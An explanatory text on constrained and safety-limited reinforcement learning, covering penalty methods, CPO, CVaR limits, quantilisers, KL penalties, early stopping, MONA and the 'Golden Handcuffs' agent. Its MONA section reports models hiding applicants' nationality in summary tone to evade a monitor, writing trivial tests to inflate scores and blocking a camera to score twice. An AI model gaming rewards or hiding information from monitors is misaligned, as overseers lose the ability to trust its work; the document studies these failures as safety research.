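Besanson fixes the penalty first and then picks a probability of violation small enough for that penalty to fail, so the example proves only that no single penalty works for every setting. This is weaker than the proposition. If the probability is known to be 0.5%, for instance, a penalty above 1,990 is enough. The proposition does hold for an agent that meets infinitely many situations whose violation probabilities get arbitrarily close to zero. A designer who cannot say how small the probabilities get faces much the same problem.

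Besanson contrasts the penalty with a CMDP that assigns a cost of 1 to a violation and sets the limit at 0, which rules out the risky action at any $\epsilon$. This holds when the expected cost is known exactly, but a learner has to estimate it from episodes. If the risky action breaks the rule once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 1,000 tries contains no violation about 90% of the time, and the learner then estimates the cost as zero. SARC therefore puts hard constraints in checks that run before the agent acts, outside both the reward and training.

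### Primal-dual training

Since nobody knows the critical multiplier in advance, *primal-dual* methods learn it together with the policy. One round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate its average cost, $\hat C$.
3. Update the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat C - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Improve the policy with any standard algorithm, using the reward $r - \lambda c$.

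The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. A fixed penalty is the special case $\eta = 0$. The designer chooses a step size instead of a penalty, which is easier because the step size affects how well training solves the problem without changing the problem itself. Ramirez and colleagues compared the Lagrangian method with fixed penalties on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The Lagrangian method met the target with step sizes spanning orders of magnitude, while no penalty from the same grid of values did.

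In the robot example, training can keep switching between the two routes without settling on the optimal policy. Suppose that $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and in each round the robot uses only the route that is better at the current $\lambda$. While it takes the fast route, its cost is 3 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The robot then switches to the slow route, where its cost is 1 under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and the robot switches back. From then on, it spends one round in four on the fast route. The average over these rounds is exactly the optimal policy, but keeping only the latest policy when training stops gives a robot that either always or never takes the fast route.

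A neural network changes more gradually, so the jumps are smaller, but the multiplier still lags behind the policy and overshoots. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, a primal-dual learner roughly met the limit until about the 350th round, when the four-legged robot learned to run and its constraint cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward.

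Control engineers have standard remedies for this lag. The basic update reacts only to the accumulated excess, while *PID Lagrangian* methods, introduced in 2020, also react to the current excess and its trend, which damps the swings. Ramirez and colleagues could solve their cosine problem with the Lagrangian method only by adding a correction of this type with enough damping. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a running estimate of disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. It treats the basic and PID updates as special cases and reports less oscillation than either in simulation.

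### Constrained policy optimisation and the Safety Gym results

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to keep every policy along the way close to the limit, where a primal-dual method aims only for a final policy that complies. Each update solves a small constrained problem around the current policy $\pi_k$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

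Here $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the current expected cost, and the advantages $A_R$ and $A_C$ measure how much more reward or cost an action brings than the current policy's usual behaviour in that state. The last condition keeps the new action probabilities close to the old ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the estimates are accurate only for policies close to the current one. CPO computes the multiplier from scratch in every update.

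Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an exact update is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This is a loose guarantee for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. The working algorithm also replaces the exact problem with linear and quadratic approximations. If the policy has drifted too far over the limit, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. As a further margin, most of the experiments added to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

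In those experiments CPO brought the cost almost straight to the limit, while the primal-dual method often over- or under-corrected. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments that rearrange their obstacles at the start of every episode, and found that CPO did worse there than Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym*, described this as overturning a previous result in the field. Achiam was also an author of the CPO paper. A likely reason for CPO's poor performance is that it does not keep track of past errors. If its cost estimates are slightly too low in every update, it can stay above the limit indefinitely, whereas a multiplier keeps rising until the measured cost comes down.

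Both kinds of method have trouble near the limit. In the 2025 thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Feng traces excessive violations to the pursuit of maximum reward in every update. Cost estimates from limited samples contain errors, so an optimiser that looks for the policy with the highest reward and an estimated cost below the limit will tend to find one whose cost it has underestimated. Feng's algorithm becomes more cautious when a violation is likely. In the best case, it reduced violations by 99% compared with recent methods, at similar task performance. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's local update.

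### Limiting the tail instead of the average

All of this enforces a limit on the mean. Replacing the mean with CVaR requires one more variable. The definition of CVaR as a minimum over a threshold, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced, means that the constraint $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le d$ holds exactly when some threshold $t$ satisfies

$$t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(Z - t,\, 0)\big] \le d.$$

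Training can therefore search for the policy and the threshold together:

$$\max_{\pi,\,t}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\left(t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(Z-t,0)\big] - d\right).$$

For fixed $t$ and $\lambda$, this is again an expected value to maximise. The multiplier moves as before. The threshold $t$ rises when more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have losses above it and falls when fewer do, so for a fixed policy it settles at the value at risk. The effect of another unit of cost depends on whether the total has already passed $t$, so the policy generally needs the running cost as part of its state.

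For the delivery robot, a single delivery has a cost of 4 with probability $p$. When $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the CVaR is $4p/\alpha$, so a limit of 1 gives $p = \alpha/4$ and a reward of $6 + \alpha$, which matches the earlier answer of 7 when $\alpha = 1$. If the limit applies to the worst half of deliveries, the robot can take the fast route one time in eight and earns 6.5. If it applies to the worst 5%, the robot can take the fast route one time in 80 and earns 6.05, which removes almost all of the benefit of randomising.

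The search for $t$ can get stuck, because the best reward may have several peaks as $t$ varies. According to *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), earlier methods for CVaR constraints guaranteed only a local optimum. The paper's method trains policies for many candidate values of the extra variables, gradually concentrates on the best candidates, and provably converges to a global optimum for finite problems. It covers all *spectral* risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles of the loss, with weights that never decrease as outcomes get worse. In simulated driving and walking tasks, it earned the most reward among the methods that met the limits. To keep the comparison fair, however, its networks did not receive the running cost, which the theory requires as an input, so the experiments provide little evidence about the guarantee.

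#### Risk at each step

Lee and colleagues avoid the running cost by applying the risk measure to the losses at individual steps, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action, instead of to the total loss of an episode. Their risk measures are *optimised certainty equivalents*, which for losses have the form $\inf_t\{t + \mathbb{E}[g(Z-t)]\}$. CVaR is the case $g(u) = \max(u,0)/\alpha$. The threshold $t$ then enters a modified reward for each step, so any standard algorithm can train the policy. They prove that the Lagrangian problem is equivalent to the original if, for every threshold in some region around the best one, some policy strictly satisfies the constraint. That region is unknown in practice, so they search for the threshold heuristically.

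Limiting risk at each step is different from limiting risk over an episode. Suppose every episode has 100 steps. One policy incurs a cost of 1 at a single step of every episode. Another incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100, but a cost of 1 at every step of the remaining one. With equal weight on all steps, both policies incur a cost at 1% of steps, so they have the same risk per step. But the average total cost over the worst 1% of episodes is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second.

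Lee and colleagues compared their method with an unconstrained learner on navigation tasks, adding noise to the robots' actions. In a task with obstacles around a goal, the average cost fell from 45.09 to 0 and the reward from 21.89 to 13.56. In a button-pressing task, the cost fell from 150.76 to 0, but the reward fell from 24.29 to 2.58. In a pushing task, the reward rose from 0.93 to 2.42. These averages cover ten episodes each, so even where the average cost was 0, as many as a quarter of all episodes could still incur a cost.

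The navigation tasks are also a poor test of the tail measure, because the cost at each step is either 0 or 1. If a fraction $q \le \alpha$ of steps has a cost of 1, the CVaR is $q/\alpha$. Limiting the CVaR to $d < 1$ is then the same as limiting the average cost to $\alpha d$, so a stricter ordinary constraint would have had the same effect. The speed-limit tasks are more informative because speed varies continuously. The learned threshold in those tasks settled at the intended quantile of the speed distribution, after long training and some tuning of the step sizes.

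#### Penalising only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, keep the total cost of an episode but fix the threshold at the budget $b$. Their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(Z - b,\, 0)\big] \le 0,$$

with a small tolerance in practice. The policy receives its remaining budget as an input, and training starts episodes with random budgets between 0 and 30, so a user can set the limit afterwards without retraining. A second network predicts the whole distribution of future reward and cost, which lets the algorithm compute the expected excess. The multiplier is also a function of the budget.

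Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested the parts separately on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards. The figures are for a budget of 25, with five training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each:

| Version | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Same, but limiting average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
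| Excess limit, trained for one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Plain Lagrangian method | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

Limiting the excess reduced the share of over-budget episodes by about three quarters and slightly lowered reward. The average excess per episode, counting episodes within budget as zero, fell from about 7.6 to 0.6, still above the zero that the constraint requires. Training for a single budget came closer to zero.

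The full method beat every earlier method that Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested on all 16 navigation tasks of the benchmark. But the benchmark requires only that the average cost stay below 25, and by that standard the plain Lagrangian version in the table did even better. So on this task, the gain over earlier methods seems to come mostly from the shared architecture, such as the network that predicts distributions. The tail constraint accounts for the drop in bad episodes.

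#### Comparing whole distributions for language models

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, limits only the average harm score of a language model's answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of scores with that of a reference model. One cost distribution is better than another in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance* if it is at least as low at every quantile. Since training cannot easily impose this condition, they require a minimum total improvement:

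$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\ 0\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$ and $w$ says how much each quantile matters. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a version of CVaR, and equal weights relate to the mean.

The formula counts improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose the reference model's cost is always 0, and a new model has a cost of −20 for 90% of answers and 100 for the rest. With equal weights the improvement is 18, which passes a requirement of 10 even though the worst answers are much worse. Chittepu and colleagues include the missing term for deteriorations in their theory and say that it typically approaches zero during training. Putting more weight on the tail gives more protection. If all the weight is on the worst 10% of answers, the new model's improvement is zero and it fails the requirement.

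They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with $\kappa = 10$ and compared it with Safe RLHF under a matching limit on average cost. The share of safe answers was 55% before reinforcement learning, 93% with Safe RLHF and 97% with CVaR weights. Equal weights gave 92%, and weights concentrated at a single quantile gave 88%, so the advantage depended on the weighting. The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its answers scored lower on helpfulness.

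The same cost model that had guided the training also judged that comparison. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, Chittepu and colleagues used another language model as the judge. It rated the CVaR version better than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and worse in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Results varied by several points between training runs, so this is no clear difference. Weights that rise exponentially towards the tail did somewhat better, with 28.0% of cases rated better than Safe RLHF and 19.9% rated worse.

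### Deterministic policies and several limits

Further limits on expected cost are easy to add as long as the policy may randomise. Each one adds a constraint to the linear programme or a multiplier to primal-dual training. Separate limits can also raise reward and lower total cost. In a harder driving task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each of three types of cost its own budget of 15 and obtained a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. With one combined budget, the reward was 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

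Ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder. Suppose the robot makes three deliveries per episode under a total cost limit of 7. Taking the fast route adds 10, 7 and 5 to the reward of the first, second and third deliveries, and 5, 4 and 3 to their cost. A randomised policy can take the fast route on the first delivery and half the time on the second, which adds 13.5 to the reward on average. Without randomness, the best choice is to take it on the second and third deliveries, which adds 12. Rounding the randomised solution down would leave the fast route on only the first delivery, which adds 10.

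This is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the known results:

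| Type of limit | Randomised policy | Deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|
| One limit on expected cost | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Several limits on expected cost | Polynomial time | NP-hard even to find a permitted policy |
| Limit on the probability of excess, or on cost in every episode | NP-hard | NP-hard |

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient method for computing near-optimal deterministic policies under one constraint. The constraint can limit the expected cost, the cost of every possible episode, or the running cost at every moment. For limits on the running cost, *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that computing even a roughly optimal policy that complies exactly is NP-hard in general, so the paper allows the cost to exceed the budget slightly.

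McMahan's 2025 result also allows small violations of the limits, but it covers a much wider class of problems. For any fixed number of constraints, including mixtures of different types, the algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best permitted one and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. At every step, it divides the budget among the possible next states. Each division is a knapsack problem, which the algorithm solves approximately by rounding the costs. This was the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints, and no efficient algorithm can offer a better type of guarantee unless P = NP.

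For a chance constraint, the tolerance applies to the probability as well as the cost. If a policy may exceed its budget in at most 0.1% of episodes, a tolerance of 0.01 would allow 1.1%. A useful tolerance must be much smaller than the permitted probability, which requires finer rounding and more computation. The main algorithm also needs a finite model with known probabilities, so it does not guarantee that neural-network training will produce a compliant policy.

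## Limiting the optimiser instead of the outcome

A cost limit in training protects only against harms that the cost function covers. Another approach leaves harm undefined and restricts how far optimisation can move a policy from behaviour that people already accept. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A known *base policy*, such as the way human drivers behave, is acceptably safe.
2. Harm grows at a limited rate as a policy moves away from the base policy.
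3. The designer can cap the distance between the two policies.

If all three premises hold, the trained policy can do only limited harm, even of a kind nobody foresaw. The methods differ mainly in how they measure distance. The second premise is a theorem for some measures but can fail for others.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantiliser* in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantiliser ranks actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution $D$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

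The safety bound takes one line to derive. An action in the top fraction has probability $D(a)/q$, and an action below it has probability zero (an action on the boundary falls in between). So the quantiliser's probabilities satisfy $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$, and for any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

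Let the cost be 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. If the base policy causes a disaster once in 100,000 actions, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ causes one at most once in 1,000 actions, and this bound holds even if nobody has specified which actions are disasters.

Suppose the delivery robot's base policy copies a human courier who takes the fast route on 5% of deliveries, at an average cost of 0.2. With $q = 0.2$, the robot picks at random from the highest-reward fifth of the courier's choices. A quarter of those are fast trips, so the robot takes the fast route 25% of the time and its average cost is 1. This matches the best permitted policy from the linear programme, but here the designer needed to know only the courier's average cost, not the cost of each route.

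Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee has higher expected utility. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single action, so no action can have a probability above $D(a)/q$. Expected utility is highest when actions are given this maximum probability in order of rank, starting from the top, until the total reaches 1.

Drawing $N$ actions from the base policy and keeping the best has a similar effect, because it makes any action at most $N$ times as likely as under the base policy. This bound is only useful if the base policy's chance of disaster per action is much lower than $1/N$. In Wachi and colleagues' example of filtered answers, 1% of samples were unsafe, so with 100 samples the upper bound on the chance of choosing an unsafe answer is 100%.

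The guarantee also assumes that the base policy's harms are not offset by hidden benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the designer's true goal into an explicit reward that the program receives and an implicit part that it does not. If the implicit part is never positive and lowers the base policy's performance by at most $k$ on average, the quantiliser's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus $k/q$. If the implicit part can be positive or negative and of any size, no such guarantee exists. Suppose half of the courier's choices do 1,000 units of unrecorded good and the other half do 1,000 units of unrecorded harm. The average is zero, so the courier seems harmless, but the harmful half could also be the half with the highest explicit reward, which is the half a quantiliser with $q = 0.5$ would choose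 from.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately wrong rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling over. The quantilisers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. On all three tasks, they beat agents that maximised the wrong reward. But a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse on the other two, a car in a valley and video pinball. The theory gives a guarantee only for pinball. A shortage of data may partly explain the worse results, since the best 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations but only 4 of the 380 pinball games.

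### When the choice repeats

If the robot quantilises every decision separately, the factors of $1/q$ multiply. Suppose blocking a fire station does serious harm only if it happens on three deliveries in a row. The courier blocks the station on 1% of deliveries, independently each time, so he does the harm in one of every million sequences of three. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ may block it on 10% of deliveries and do the harm in one of every thousand sequences, which is $1/q^3$ times as often. Over $T$ decisions the factor is $1/q^T$.

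Quantilising once over whole sequences of actions keeps the factor at $1/q$ but gains less reward. If the reward is a sum of 100 independent, roughly normal amounts, picking from the best 1% of whole sequences gains about a tenth as much as picking from the best 1% of actions at every step.

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, use the compounding factor as a rule for training. In no state may the new policy take any action more than $\alpha$ times as often as the base policy does. (A quantiliser at every step is the case $\alpha = 1/q$.) The probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. A new policy changes only the action probabilities, so each of the $T$ actions can raise the product by a factor of at most $\alpha$. Adding up all the episodes that break the rule gives

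$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{new}}(\text{violation}) \le \alpha^T\, \mathbb{P}_{\text{base}}(\text{violation}).$$

The proof does not require a model of the environment, but it assumes that the environment stays the same. Before each action, the program replaces the new policy's proposed distribution with the closest one that satisfies the ratio limit.

In the experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. From about 10,000 episodes, Cloete and colleagues estimated that the base policy failed at most 0.9% of the time. They capped episodes at 21 steps and had the policy act a tenth as often as usual, only to keep $T$ small. Even so, the guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate reached 100% at an $\alpha$ of about 1.25, which made it useless. At $\alpha = 1.12$ the bound was 10%, and the average successful trip was only 2.1% shorter.

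Measured failure rates were far below the guarantee. An upper estimate from 1,000 test episodes stayed near 2.5% over this whole range. It was near 2.5% even at $\alpha = 1$, where the two policies are identical, so the gap from 0.9% there comes from the smaller sample. A policy trained under the ratio limit still had an estimate of 2.5% at $\alpha = 100$, with trips 14.3% shorter. A policy trained without regard for the hazard failed much more often when the researchers applied the same loose limit afterwards. The good results at high $\alpha$ are therefore partly due to how the policy was trained, and the theorem does not explain them.

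### Penalties on divergence

Training of language models usually relies on a softer restriction. It maximises a learned reward $\hat r$ minus a penalty for moving away from a base model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average of logarithms, so it does not cap the largest probability ratio. A policy can make a very rare answer a million times more likely and incur only a small penalty if the answer remains fairly rare.

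This matters when the reward model has *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that the probability of a huge error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the base model's answers have an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and that these answers are no better than average in reality. A new policy can pick such answers occasionally and otherwise copy the base model:

| Size of error sought | Probability under base model | Probability under new policy | Gain in average learned reward | KL divergence |
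|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | At least 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | At least 1,000 | 0.02 |

The second policy gains ten times as much learned reward with less divergence, but neither is more useful than the base model. Raising $\beta$ does not help, because the gain can grow without limit while the penalty shrinks. With a light tail, where the tail probability is $e^{-t}$, a gain of 100 by the first method would require a divergence of about 100.

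Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but no more real utility than the base model. With light-tailed errors, the best policies reach arbitrarily high utility as the penalty weakens. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different, because heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

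If the rare answers were harmful as well as overrated, the first policy in the table would do harm a million times as often as the base model. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ could do harm at most 100 times as often, however heavy-tailed the errors are. A cap on the ratio therefore supports the second premise in a way that a cap on KL divergence does not.

### Stopping early

Training can also stop before the policy reaches the maximum proxy reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when it should. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the paper's setting, the true reward rises at first as training increases the proxy reward, but may later fall.

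Their explanation uses the state-action frequencies of the linear programme. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. In a two-dimensional example, every policy is a point $(x, y)$ with $x$ between 0 and 4 and $y$ between 0 and $3 - x/2$. The proxy reward is $y$ and the true reward is $x + y$, so their directions are 45° apart.

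Training starts at $(2, 0)$ and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It first goes straight up to $(2, 2)$, which raises the true reward from 2 to 4. There it hits the sloping edge and can raise $y$ further only by moving along the edge to $(0, 3)$. This raises the proxy from 2 to 3 but lowers the true reward from 4 to 3.

Someone who knows only the proxy cannot detect this fall. But if they also know that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, they can stop training as soon as the direction of travel is more than $90° - \theta$ from the proxy's direction. Beyond that angle, some possible true reward would be falling. In the example, the slide along the edge is 63° from the proxy's direction and the threshold is 45°, so training stops at $(2, 2)$. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this is the latest point at which stopping is certain to avoid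 the fall.

The researchers tested 30,400 combinations of small environments, rewards and proxies. The true reward fell late in training in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevents such a fall, but the researchers acknowledge that it can give up quite a lot of reward because it is designed for the worst case. If the true reward in the example had been $y$ all along, stopping at $(2, 2)$ would have needlessly given up a third of it.

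Readers raised a deeper objection in the comments on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that introduced the paper. If a proxy is within $\epsilon$ of the true utility everywhere, maximising it loses at most $2\epsilon$, so the serious failures come from proxies that stop resembling the goal in new situations, as when a bounty on dead snakes leads people to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that their angle gives weight to all states and actions, including those that current behaviour never reaches, so such a proxy would count as distant from the true reward. That answers the objection in principle, but it requires the designer to know how the proxy performs in situations nobody has seen. The researcher conceded that many of the quantities the method needs are hard to approximate.

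### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Karwowski and colleagues also found that the late fall is milder when the agent gives little weight to future reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on short-sightedness. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for everything that follows, so a program can learn to prepare a trick in one step and profit from it later. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) chooses each action to maximise only

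$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The program can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. The restriction here is on distance from what the overseer understands, so the overseer's judgement takes the place of the base policy.

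In one of the experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its results.

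In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score was high but its code was poor. MONA lowered the measured score but improved the code. In the third experiment, set in a small grid world, the agent could block a camera and then score twice. The fully short-sighted agent never did this, but agents with long enough horizons did.

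MONA fails if the approval depends on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task, the smuggling returned. MONA also does not prevent tricks that need only one step, such as code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. The loan experiment is weaker evidence about evading monitors than it seems. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid nationality, probably because it already tended not to mention it before training.

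### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, limit optimisation by making an agent wary of novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its predicted value drops to $-1$ or below, it hands control to a *mentor*, a trusted human or policy. To learn from mentors, it also follows them at random times, but less often as time goes on.

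If the agent assigns probability $p$ to a future in which every reward is $-L$, its predicted value is at most $1 - (L+1)p$. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover. The agent assigns some probability to every computable environment, and more to those with shorter descriptions. The hypothesis that everything goes wrong once $E$ happens therefore keeps some probability for any event $E$ that has never happened, and more if $E$ is simple to describe.

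Ebtekar and Cohen prove two main results:

- **Safety.** Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$. If $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, for a constant $C$, the optimising part of the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor has caused it.
- **Capability.** For any $\epsilon > 0$, the number of the first $T$ steps at which the agent is worse than its best mentor by at least $\epsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$. (Mentors that it samples too rarely do not count.)

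They also bound the expected number of safety handovers by

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w_\mu$ is the initial weight on the true environment. So the agent eventually acts for itself almost all the time. But "eventually" can be very late, because each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$. For a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to recognise, $L$ has to be at least about $10^{30}$ times a constant, and the bound on handovers grows in proportion.

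The results are purely theoretical, and no computer can run the agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent avoids harmless or beneficial novelty as well as dangerous novelty, and that it might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor may be unable to stop. The safety theorem also depends entirely on the mentors, because once a mentor has caused $E$, the agent can eventually do the same.

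### Unsafe base policies

Every bound that multiplies the base policy's harm depends on how safe the base policy is. If the base policy is a driver who crashes on 1% of trips, the bound on the crash rate of a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ is 100%. Human behaviour is often the natural choice of base policy, but it includes recklessness and fraud, which may well be over-represented among the actions with the highest measured reward.

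Someone also has to show that the base policy is safe. If $N$ independent test episodes contain no violation, the method that Cloete and colleagues use gives confidence $1-\beta$ that the violation rate is at most $\epsilon$, where $\beta = (1-\epsilon)^N$. To be 99.9% confident of a rate of at most 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 690,000 episodes without a violation. The factor $1/q$ applies even to harms that nobody has described, but measuring the base policy's harm requires a description of the harm, or at least a judge who can recognise it.

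### Whether limited optimisation limits value

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that restraint is unavoidable for an agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that such an objective must contain about people's true preferences if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely:

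$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the lowest true value that counts as safe, $u$ is roughly the value of optimising an arbitrary objective, and $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. Since the designer cannot know which outcomes will be attainable, the objective has to rank a great many of them correctly.

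Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement for a coding agent could be millions or billions of terabytes. The estimate is very sensitive to $u$. With $v = 0.5$, $u = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the formula gives 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is feasible. Their much larger figure depends on safe outcomes being so rare that it takes terabytes to pick one out. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. An extension lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, but still treats the groups as unrelated.

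A second theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with a KL penalty that keeps it close to policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment. Under a mild condition, some combination of objective and optimisation strength does better than those starting policies, however few bits the designer can supply. The theorem proves that such a combination exists, but doesn't show how to find it or how much better the result will be.

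Marklund and colleagues add that limiting capability also limits the value an AI system can produce. A limited agent does produce less value than one that fully optimises the right objective, but it often produces more than one that optimises the wrong objective without restraint. In the two-dimensional example, stopping early earns a true reward of 4, compared with 3 for full optimisation of the proxy and 5, at $(4, 1)$, for full optimisation of the true reward. In the coding experiment with MONA, the more restricted training likewise produced better code.

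The loss is largest where the proxy is accurate and nobody would have approved the best strategy. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because its value surprised the people who would have had to approve it. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, as an alternative to restraint, agents could keep learning people's preferences while in use, but their theorems do not cover this case.

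## Testing a finished policy for compliance

Even when training imposes a limit or restricts the optimiser, the finished policy may still break the requirement. A compliance check examines the policy after training ends. Most checks don't require knowing how the policy was trained, so a tester can apply the same check to policies from any training method.

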